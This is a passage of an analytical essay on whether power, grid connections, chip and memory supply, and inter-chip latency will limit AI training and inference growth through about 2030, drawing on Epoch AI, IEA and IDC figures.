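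The equipment shortage affects both power stations and connections. Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are among the scarcest equipment. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026) reports that the wait for one has roughly doubled since the AI boom began. Shortages of small parts can delay a whole transformer. One such part, a bushing for the switch that adjusts the voltage, takes three to five years to arrive. Manufacturers are expanding, but a new factory takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

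| What the developer needs | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines, from order to operation | 18–24 months | Epoch AI |
| Large, more efficient gas plant | 36–48 months | Epoch AI |
| Most critical electrical equipment | More than a year | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Transformers | 4–5 years | NYU DRI |
| Grid connection for a new power station (median, 2023) | 55 months | Works in Progress |
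| Grid connection in several large cities | 7–10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| New long-distance power line | About 10 years | Epoch AI |

A data centre takes one or two years to build, but a grid connection may take longer, leaving the developer with a finished building and no power. Developers can instead buy small turbines, which can supply power by about the time the building is ready.

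### Paying to skip the queue

Small turbines burn more fuel for the same output and can cost over 50% more than large plants. Buyers accept this because electricity is cheap compared with chips. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the cost of building a gas plant just for a training run. An H100 chip cost about $30,000, and its share of the plant would cost $1,500 to $4,000, depending on whether the plant captured its carbon emissions. Running the plant would cost another $2,000 per chip, so power would add at most 20% to the cost of the chips.

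Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40% by 2030. A dollar would then buy chips with eight times the computing power, but each operation would need a quarter as much electricity, so a dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as much power.

Waiting for power costs more than paying extra for small turbines. A 1 GW site holds about 590,000 H100s, worth $18 billion at about $30,000 each. Since a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, chips that sit idle for a year lose about a third of their value, or $6 billion. Building and running the gas plant would cost at most $3.5 billion. Paying 50% more for a plant without carbon capture adds less than $800 per chip, under 3% of the chip's price, and can bring the power 18 months sooner.

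Paying more can't shorten the wait for every buyer, though. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power equipment now commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue. Until the new factories open, these payments mostly shift equipment from buyers with less money to buyers with more.

### Ways around the grid

The most common alternative to grid power is burning gas on site. When xAI opened Colossus in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory diseases, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), a summary of research by the data firm Sightline Climate, reports that by February 2026 less than 10% of large data-centre projects planned to generate some or all of their own power,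 but these projects made up nearly half of the announced capacity.

Many of these projects may never get built. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the International Energy Agency's (IEA) summary of its 2026 report, cites satellite tracking showing that many were still at an early stage. Power demand from AI data centres also swings quickly and widely, which gas plants struggle to follow. Batteries can smooth these swings, so the IEA considers them critical for the next generation of sites. American battery capacity grew by about 20 GW between 2024 and 2025.

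Data centres could also use the grid's spare capacity if they agreed to cut back at peak times. One study that Epoch AI cites found room for 76 GW of new data centres if they reduced their annual electricity use by 0.25%. The study spread the cuts over 85 hours a year, during which a data centre would use about a quarter less power. Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee, and a Texas law now requires large new users to accept them. Nobody has tried this at anything like 76 GW, and technology companies objected when PJM proposed a scheme that could become compulsory.

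Nuclear power is slower. American Experiment's *Boom or bust?* reports that Microsoft has agreed to help reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Data-centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from small modular reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in 2026, but the agreements depend on developers getting a new kind of reactor to work commercially. Google is also exploring solar-powered data centres in space, which would need no grid connection.

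Other developers build where power is available. They buy land in several places and drop the sites that run into trouble, or pay a premium for land that already has a grid connection. They can also split a training run across several sites.

### Ceiling, queue or false alarm?

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and called this a significant challenge for a country whose electricity demand had grown less than 1% a year for two decades. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* that power could limit American innovation. Chips once got faster without needing much more power, but that is no longer true, and training a model now resembles an industrial process that runs continuously.

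Epoch AI's December 2025 essay argues that power will add months, not years, to construction times. It says American electricity supply stagnated because demand did. If the country had been unable to build, prices should have risen, but they stayed roughly flat after inflation for twenty years. The essay counts more than 200 GW of gas turbines that manufacturers plan to produce by 2030, about 40 GW of usable solar power, and the 76 GW from flexible demand.

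American buyers account for only 20 to 40% of the turbine makers' revenue, which suggests that 40 to 80 GW of the total would go to the United States. Planners count on about 80% of that at peak times, leaving 32 to 64 GW for all American customers. To reach 100 GW for AI, data centres would have to outbid other buyers, which they can probably afford to do, or rely on flexible demand. But the largest site's capacity grows 2.3x a year, so a single six-month delay would reduce the largest site in early 2030 from 9 GW to about 6 GW.

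Works in Progress agrees that the country has enough electricity and blames the connection queue. It proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, so that serious projects could overtake speculative ones. Texas already lets power stations connect before grid upgrades are finished if they accept being switched off when lines are full. This helps explain why its queue moves fastest. Better rules could shorten the wait for studies, but they can't speed up transformer deliveries.

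Amory Lovins, Mills's opponent in 1999, thinks forecasters are overestimating demand again. He argued in 2025 that the growth of AI's electricity needs is limited and highly uncertain, and that if a utility builds for a data centre that never opens, its other customers can end up paying. He would pair AI data centres with solar power and build no new gas, coal or nuclear plants for them. Koomey and Masanet also complain in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many recent assessments lack rigour.

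Demand is growing much faster than it did in the 2010s. The IEA found that data centres' electricity use rose 17% worldwide in 2025, and S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports a 25% rise in the grid power supplied to American data centres, including those that mine cryptocurrency. Efficiency is improving faster too, with electricity per operation falling about 29% a year, but the computing power of new AI chips grows 2.5x a year. By Odlyzko's test, the power those chips need is multiplied each year by

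2.5 × 0.71 ≈ 1.8

Lovins has a stronger case about the utilities. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) puts their high-confidence commitments to large customers at 303 GW, three times what Ostrovsky says American AI could demand in 2030. Some of those customers aren't data centres, but utilities that build for all of them could repeat the fibre glut.

### Is half of the capacity planned for 2026 late?

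In spring 2026 many news outlets reported problems with half of the data centres planned for that year. TechSpot (2026) wrote that 30 to 50% of those planned in the United States would be "delayed or canceled", and NYU DRI blamed a shortage of power hardware. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced the claim to a Bloomberg article of 1 April, based on figures from Sightline Climate.

Sightline's own text, which Wang published in February, is milder. Developers planned to open at least 16 GW worldwide in 2026, and Sightline expected 30 to 50% of that capacity to be delayed past the end of the year. This was a forecast of delays, not a count of cancellations. Even if half were delayed, 8 GW would open in 2026, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025, a record according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

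The forecast also fits poorly with Sightline's other figures. In February, Sightline found only 5 GW under construction and said that building typically takes 12 to 18 months. At that pace, hardly any of the other 11 GW could open by December, so more than two thirds of the 16 GW total would be late. Either Sightline expected unusually fast building or its count was incomplete. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that two companies alone were building more than 5 GW in the United States. The group's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for rented sites. The group is criticising a competitor, but satellite images can show how much is under construction.

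Power caused only some of the delays. Sightline attributes them to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a site in New Jersey that was held up by late deliveries and slow installation of cooling equipment. In Texas, they found that the causes included weather, permits and a redesign for new chips. Power was the main problem at Oracle's site in New Mexico. The developers failed to get permits for gas turbines, then switched to fuel cells but couldn't get approval for the pipeline to supply them. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect that site to get its first power in 2029.

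### Neighbours and voters

Local opposition, which had slowed the New Mexico project at every step, has since grown. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area.

Electricity bills are one reason. Arshad cites a Cornell University study of four grids, which found that data centres paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025. The study estimated that data centres had raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. Wholesale prices make up 30 to 50% of a household bill, so this could add 6 to 10% to bills if suppliers passed it all on. But Ostrovsky cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research which found that states with growing demand tended to have lower retail prices, because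 utilities could spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales.

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that opposition mostly stopped projects that existed only on paper. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there. The November votes may matter more. The analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (reported in Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is nearly twice what American AI might need in 2030, so developers could lose much of it and still build enough. But they would have to find other sites with spare power and willing neighbours, and would usually have to start again with permits and a grid connection.

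## Chips and memory: can factories keep up?

A data centre with power and willing neighbours still needs AI chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. TSMC has since expanded faster than it planned, but AI's demand for memory has grown so fast that phone makers can't get enough of it.

### From wafer to finished part

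Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide by the think tank IAPS. TSMC then prints the design onto a *wafer*, a thin disc of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across, and cuts the wafer into *logic dies*, the pieces that do the arithmetic. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that can print the finest features, which are smaller than a virus.

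SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. TSMC joins the memory and the logic dies into one part, a step called *advanced packaging*. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished part ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. A shortage at any step delays the finished part.

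Wafers were plentiful in 2024. The 2 million H100s that analysts expected that year would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for chips of that generation. But TSMC could package only about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and new packaging plants need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. Memory makers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they would make until 2026. They expected to double or triple their HBM output in 2024, largely by switching production from the ordinary DRAM used in phones and computers.

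The pattern was similar in 2025. Four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic dies. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks. The packaging figure is a share of capacity, so the plants were nearly full. The memory figure is weaker evidence of a bottleneck because it is a share of the market. AI chips are the main use for HBM, so they would account for most purchases even in a glut.

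Costs are better evidence that memory was scarce. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Newer chips also carry more memory, so higher prices explain only part of the rise. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* quotes a Micron executive who called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" he had seen in 25 years in the industry.

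The slack in wafers won't last indefinitely either. If AI chips use 12% of advanced logic, the headroom is about 8. Spending on their logic dies grew about 2.3x in 2025, while Epoch AI expected the supply of advanced wafers to grow 5 to 20% a year. With 15% growth in supply and steady wafer prices, the headroom lasts

ln 8.3 / ln(2.3 / 1.15) ≈ 3 years

By about 2028, making AI chips would take every advanced wafer, including those that now go into phones. One customer has dominated a TSMC production line before. In 2023, Apple took around 90% of the output of TSMC's newest line.

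### Were there enough chips?

In 2024, Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100% a year. It assumed that a single developer might hold 10 to 40% of the world's chips in 2030 and devote about 80% of its share to training. Its median estimate was that one training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs slightly under 20 million, so chips would prevent it only if supply fell below that range.

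Packaging capacity grew faster than the forecast assumed. TSMC's capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. It grew about 2.6x in the first year and 1.9x in the second, compared with the 1.6x a year that TSMC had announced plans for.

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Each chip gets about 1.6x more powerful a year, so the number of chips has grown about 60% a year, near the middle of the forecast range. Part of the improvement in each chip came from shrinking number formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and they can't shrink much further.

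Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. Epoch AI thought the world would need about 100 million for one developer to do a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5x, the total will pass 100 million in late 2027. Even if yearly sales stay flat after 2026, the total will reach that number in 2028.

The median forecast requires far more chips. A developer with 15% of the world's chips, using 80% of them for one run, could use 100 million in that run only once the world had about 830 million. If the world's total grows 2.5x a year, it will reach that level around the end of 2029, so the forecast is roughly on course. But this assumes that companies can keep paying for the growth and that nothing interrupts production at TSMC. An interruption there would affect almost every chip designer at once,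 much as a fault in shared software affected many networks in 1986.

### Why 3.3x became 2.5x

In January 2026, Epoch AI had put growth at 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7x to 4.1x. That trend started in 2022 and so included 2023, when sales grew about 6x after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year at 6x followed by two at 2.5x gives an average of

(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

so both figures can be right. The later one is a better guide to the future. Over five years, a forecaster using 3.3x would predict yearly sales four times as high as one using 2.5x.

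Growth may still be slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it wasn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. But Epoch AI also reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. One supplier's strong quarter doesn't prove much about the trend, and nor does a brief lull. Huston wrongly projected from such a lull that the routing table would shrink.

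### Phone buyers pay for the memory shortage

Much of AI's extra memory was reallocated from other buyers. The market research firm IDC found that AI orders and multiyear supply agreements absorb about half of the world's capacity for DRAM and flash storage (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). IDC expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026 and another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the fewest since 2005.

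The forecasts for phones are similar. In December, IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall 14% in 2026 and 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, and that the average price would reach $682, as reported by Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. In August, IDC analysts Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) had forecast in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that the average price would rise 27.6% to $581 in 2026. That implies a price of about $455 in 2025, so the average would rise by about half within two years.

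The shortage falls almost entirely on cheap phones. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025 and that IDC expects 180 million in 2027. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 735 million phones at $200 or more in 2025 and 773 million in 2027. Some of the 2027 phones will be the same cheap models at higher prices. The average price would also rise if manufacturers made fewer cheap phones, so the increase in the average overstates how much more a given phone will cost.

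IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease until late 2028. Until then, AI companies can get more memory by outbidding phone makers. But if AI companies and other buyers with long contracts already get half of all memory, taking the rest can at most double their combined supply.

### Why generating text needs so much memory

Chips also have to run models for users, and for that the speed of memory often matters more than the speed of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576,000 gigabytes a second from its memory to its processors, so reading all the parameters once takes

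500 / 576,000 ≈ 0.00087 seconds

A model normally writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The rack has to read the parameters again for each token. With a single user, the arithmetic takes less than a thousandth as long as the reading, so the processors are almost always idle.

Operators therefore serve many users at once, and each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. But the rack also has to read each user's *KV cache*, which stores results from earlier tokens in the conversation so the model doesn't have to reprocess them. At about 8,500 tokens, one user's cache takes up less than 0.3 gigabytes. At 128,000 tokens, which a long programming session can easily reach, it takes up more than 4 gigabytes. Reading just over a hundred caches of that size takes as long as reading the whole model.

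With a prompt, by contrast, the model can process all the tokens together, which keeps the processors busy but uses little memory bandwidth. Operators therefore process one user's prompt while generating another's answer, to use both at once. They can also have a small model predict the next several tokens and the large model check them in one pass. This uses spare processing power to save scarce memory bandwidth, and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

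After adjusting its model to fit 111 real tests, Epoch AI estimated that all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. It expected this capacity to grow 3.4x a year. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1x a year, but Epoch AI expected arithmetic to become the limit eventually.

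### Is demand really growing tenfold?

Demand appeared to be growing much faster than capacity. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had grown about 10x in a year. If demand grows 10x a year and capacity 3.4x, the ratio of capacity to demand falls by a factor of 2.9 every year.

Google's figure very likely counts both input and output tokens, and the worldwide total probably does too. The table converts that total into output tokens and compares it with the capacity of the Blackwell chips.

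| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Capacity (output tokens a second) | Traffic (output tokens a second) | Headroom | Time until full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 36 | 3.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 31 | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 13 | 2.4 years |

These dates are rough. Blackwell chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the true headroom could be larger. But developers also need chips for training, demand has peaks, and the leading closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. Each of these would bring the shortage closer.

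Epoch AI suggested that a shortage was near or had already begun, based partly on its estimate of potential demand. If every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, these engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The higher figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips can generate with the longest prompts.

This estimate shares some faults with the old traffic forecasts. It applies the habits of unusually heavy users to a whole profession. It also treats Apple's spending limit of $300 a day for some engineers as typical spending, just as Mills treated the power ratings on computers as their typical power use. Like Nemertes, Epoch AI was estimating demand that nobody can observe.

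The growth rate in tokens is also hard to interpret. A token from a small model costs much less to produce than one from a large model, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix of small and large models. Models also got cheaper. At launch, GPT-4o cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as GPT-4. Some of the growth in tokens was therefore a response to lower prices.

Compounding the growth rate showed that the claim of 100-day doubling was wrong, and it is useful here too. With 8,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written, current traffic comes to about 18 quadrillion output tokens a year. At Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million, those tokens would cost about $70 billion. If traffic grew tenfold a year for three years, the annual bill at that price would reach $70 trillion, more than half of the world's annual output. Demand at today's prices can't keep growing 10x a year for even three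 years. Token use could still grow that fast if tokens got much cheaper.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a more extreme figure in October 2026, with OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, doubling roughly every month. That would be growth of about 4,000x a year. The figure covers one company's staff over a short period, and they don't pay list prices for their own employer's models.

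Capacity for running agents has also grown faster than expected. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that it had grown 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for computing capacity. Agents use long prompts, for which the May estimate found the least headroom.

### Quotas and prices

Rationing and prices are more reliable signs of a shortage, because they reflect what customers are trying to buy. Anthropic has reduced users' quotas during peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Like AOL's busy signals, these limits could simply mean that one company grew faster than it could add capacity. They also suggest that Anthropic had spare capacity at night.

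The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. This is stronger evidence because it affected the whole market, and it is more significant than it looks because older chips should get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. But if demand at fixed prices were growing three times as fast as supply, it would probably have raised prices more, unless customers are very willing to use less when prices rise.

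Epoch AI expects companies to keep the largest models for valuable work such as programming, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. Smaller models are improving quickly enough that these users may not notice a decline. The shortage is therefore likely to raise prices for the best models without reducing the total number of tokens delivered.

### Taking a larger share

An AI developer can grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the total at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000, when 12 to 16 million were in operation worldwide. Google and Meta owned about a third of the total, but their AI labs probably used only half of that. The rest did other work, such as recommending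 videos, choosing advertisements and running open models.

Suppose the three companies hold a quarter of a stock that grows 2.5x a year, and their own capacity grows 4x. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/2.5, or 1.6, each year. They would hold everything after

ln 4 / ln 1.6 ≈ 2.9 years

or around the end of 2028. In practice they would have to stop sooner, because Google isn't going to switch off its advertising business. The date also depends on how fast the world's stock grows. It tripled in 2025, faster than the 2.5x at which new sales are growing, because it had started from a small base.

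| Largest share the three could hold | Time if the world's stock grows 2.5x a year | Time if it grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Three quarters | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |
| All | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |

The three companies' combined share is probably still rising. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, while the largest cloud companies' capital spending had been growing only 1.7x. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 doesn't raise the combined share, because xAI is one of the three. But other customers have already reserved much of the remaining capacity under long contracts, so the three companies may have to pay heavily to get it.

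Once their share stops rising, a hundredfold increase in their capacity will take five years at 2.5x growth, instead of 3.3 at 4x.

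## Interconnect: do delays between chips cap the size of a training run?

A developer with enough chips still has to make them all work on one model, and the chips lose time whenever they exchange results. Of Epoch AI's four limits, this one allowed the largest training runs, but it is also the one that spending more money relieves least.

Delay, or latency, is different from *bandwidth*, the amount of data a link carries per second. A second cable doubles the bandwidth between two chips, but each message still takes just as long to arrive.

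### One step after another

Each layer of a language model works on the output of the layer before it, so layer 50 cannot start until layer 49 has finished, no matter how many chips are used.

Developers divide the training text into *batches*. Chips can process all the tokens in a batch at once because the parameters change only at the end of the batch. The next batch uses the new parameters, so it can't start until the previous one is finished.

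Bigger batches mean fewer steps, but only up to a point. Each batch gives an estimate of how to adjust the parameters, much as a poll estimates what voters think, and a poll of a million people is hardly better than one of 100,000. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues conjectured in 2018 for the fall in loss from one batch of b tokens:

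ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_crit/b)

Here b_crit is the *critical batch size*, beyond which larger batches add little. Increasing the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size uses ten times as much text per step and produces 5.5 times as much progress. The next tenfold increase produces only 1.8 times as much progress.

The critical batch size grows as models improve, because a good model's remaining errors are harder to detect. In the main estimate by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with 100 times the compute can use batches 2.2 times as large. But under the Chinchilla rule, that run also uses ten times as much text, so it must process 4.6 times as many batches, one after another, in a model with more layers.

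### Adding up the microseconds

An A100, an older Nvidia chip, needs at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices, however small they are. Combining the results from chips in the same server takes another 9.2 microseconds, which makes 13.7 in total. Epoch AI counted four multiplications in a row per layer, and each batch goes through the layer twice (forward and backward), so the minimum delay per layer and batch is

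8 × 13.7 ≈ 110 microseconds

Epoch AI then assumed 120 microseconds, a run of nine months, and batches of 60 million tokens, which is rumoured to be the largest size used for GPT-4. The largest model that could finish in time had about 700 trillion parameters. By the Chinchilla rule it would train on 14,000 trillion tokens, or 233 million batches, and the run would take

6 × (7 × 10^14) × (1.4 × 10^16) ≈ 6 × 10^31 FLOP

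Fitting 233 million batches into nine months leaves a tenth of a second for each, which is enough for roughly 850 layers. Epoch AI describes the number of layers as roughly the cube root of the number of parameters, but that can't be meant literally. The cube root of 700 trillion is about 89,000, and a model that deep would need more than ten seconds per batch. The number of layers is only roughly *proportional* to the cube root. The calculation itself uses a formula fitted to the Chinchilla team's models:

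layers = 0.088 × N^0.27

This gives about 120 layers for a model the size of Llama 3.1 and about 900 for one with 700 trillion parameters.

Delays get worse when the chips working on one multiplication are in different servers, because messages have to travel up through a tree of switches and back down. Epoch AI considered a cluster of 300 million H100s, in which each exchange involves 16 servers. Messages pass through four levels of the tree in each direction, at 5 microseconds per level, which takes 40 microseconds. Other delays bring the total to about 50 microseconds per multiplication and 400 per layer, which lowers the cap on a training run to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

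That is still 35 times the size of the run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. If the largest runs grow 4x a year from Grok 4, they will reach the larger size in mid-2032. The cluster would need 15 times as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, puts the latency limit at 2 × 10^31 FLOP. It assumes batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a three-month run. Batch size and layer count affect the limit only through their ratio, which is about 33,000 tokens per layer here and 71,000 in the other calculation. The run is shorter than in the other calculation, but a shorter assumed delay per layer, 36 microseconds instead of 120, offsets this.

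Both figures are rough, because the largest possible run grows with the square of that ratio. If developers could triple the batch size without adding layers, the cap would rise ninefold.

### Efficiency goes first

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also found a much lower threshold, at which chips start to lose efficiency. For a three-month run on H100s, it is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, only 40 times the size of Grok 4's run. In larger runs, each chip spends so much time moving data that it does less than 80% of the useful work it could sustain on its own.

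Using more chips means cutting each multiplication into smaller pieces. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d^3 operations but moves only 3d^2 numbers in and out of memory. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data movement by only four. On an H100, the arithmetic and the data movement take equally long when d is about 900. With smaller pieces, the processor sits idle while it waits for data from memory. The links between chips cause the same problem.

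Developers put this off by dividing the work in several ways at once. They can give chips different text, different layers, different parts of each matrix or, in a sparse model, different experts. Falcon-180B's developers, for example, split the text 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, across 4,096 chips.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that past the threshold, ten times as many chips would do roughly five times as much work, so a rich developer could keep adding chips at about twice the cost per operation. Latency is the only true cap, because once it is the limit, ten times as many chips do no more work.

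In their formula, the threshold also grows with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run could reach about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP before losing efficiency. Epoch AI forecast a run of about that size for 2030.

The biggest uncertainty is how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tried a steeper rule reported by DeepSeek's researchers, and Epoch AI tried one that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024.

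| Rule for the critical batch size | Batch growth when compute grows 100x | Efficiency drops beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth root of compute (main estimate) | 2.2x | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.0x | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 4.6x | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

Changing the estimate barely moves the forecast date for most limits in AI, but it moves this one by years. If training runs grow 4x a year from Grok 4, they would lose efficiency in early 2028 under the first rule and in late 2036 under the last. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last rule rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models had trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They suspected that leading developers already had better measurements and weren't publishing them.

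### How the assumptions have aged

The 2024 estimate assumed servers of eight closely linked H100s, whereas Nvidia's Blackwell racks link 72 chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated the extreme case, in which any number of H100s could communicate as fast as chips in the same server. The threshold rose from 2 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. When they also cut every delay to a tenth, it rose to 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

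Real racks should fall between the baseline and the first of these cases. But faster processors offset some of the gain. The H100's threshold was slightly lower than the older A100's because Nvidia had sped up arithmetic more than data movement.

Optical links mainly add bandwidth, so they should improve efficiency more than they raise the cap set by latency. Light crosses 100 metres of fibre in half a microsecond, so most of the 5-microsecond delay between servers must come from switches, chips and software. In 2024 Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware measure.

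Sparse models have mixed effects. In simulations of H100s, they raised the efficiency threshold to 7 × 10^28 FLOP, but the simulated models sent each token to only one expert per layer. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16, so the chips have to combine 16 results, possibly from different servers.

Sparse models also train best on more text, which means more batches. At Nesov's ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter, Epoch AI's cap of 6 × 10^31 FLOP would fall to about 1.3 × 10^31, if the number of layers depends only on the active parameters.

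### Training across distant sites

If no single place can supply enough power, a developer can split a run between sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Delays of a few microseconds matter inside a building because chips that share a layer have to exchange results after almost every multiplication. Sites that work on different text exchange results only once per batch, so they can tolerate longer delays.

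Epoch AI considered a deliberately pessimistic case, an 11,000 km loop of fibre connecting the main American data-centre hubs. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and synchronising takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could therefore make 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, that allows a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, the same as the cap inside a single building. If the delays between sites and inside buildings added up instead of overlapping, the cap would be about 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP.

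Bandwidth looks like a bigger obstacle at first. Suppose the sites exchange updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, through one switch that carries 51.2 trillion bits per second. The data has to go round twice, which takes

2 × 16 trillion × 8 / 51.2 trillion = 5 seconds

At 5 seconds per batch, the largest run that fits into 300 days is about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But sixteen switches in parallel, each with its own fibres, would cut the time per batch to 0.3 seconds. Adding parallel hardware would not shorten the 110-millisecond delay, which depends on the speed of light in glass.

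Epoch AI expected links between sites to carry 4,000 to 20,000 trillion bits per second by 2030, enough for training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The links would be affordable compared with the chips, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A 6,000 km transatlantic cable that carries 200 trillion bits per second cost $165 million, so twenty of them would provide 4,000 trillion bits per second for $3.3 billion. Cables on land may cost more or less.

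Developers may still prefer not to split a training run across sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, but predicts that companies will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

### Synchronising less often

Sites can also exchange less data. In DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own text for H steps. It then reports how far its parameters have moved:

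Δ = average over all sites of (parameters before − parameters after)

A second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site starts again from the result. This optimiser has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the previous update, and works much better than simply averaging the copies. If H is 100, the sites exchange a hundredth as much data. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites reductions of up to 500 times for models of up to 10 billion parameters.

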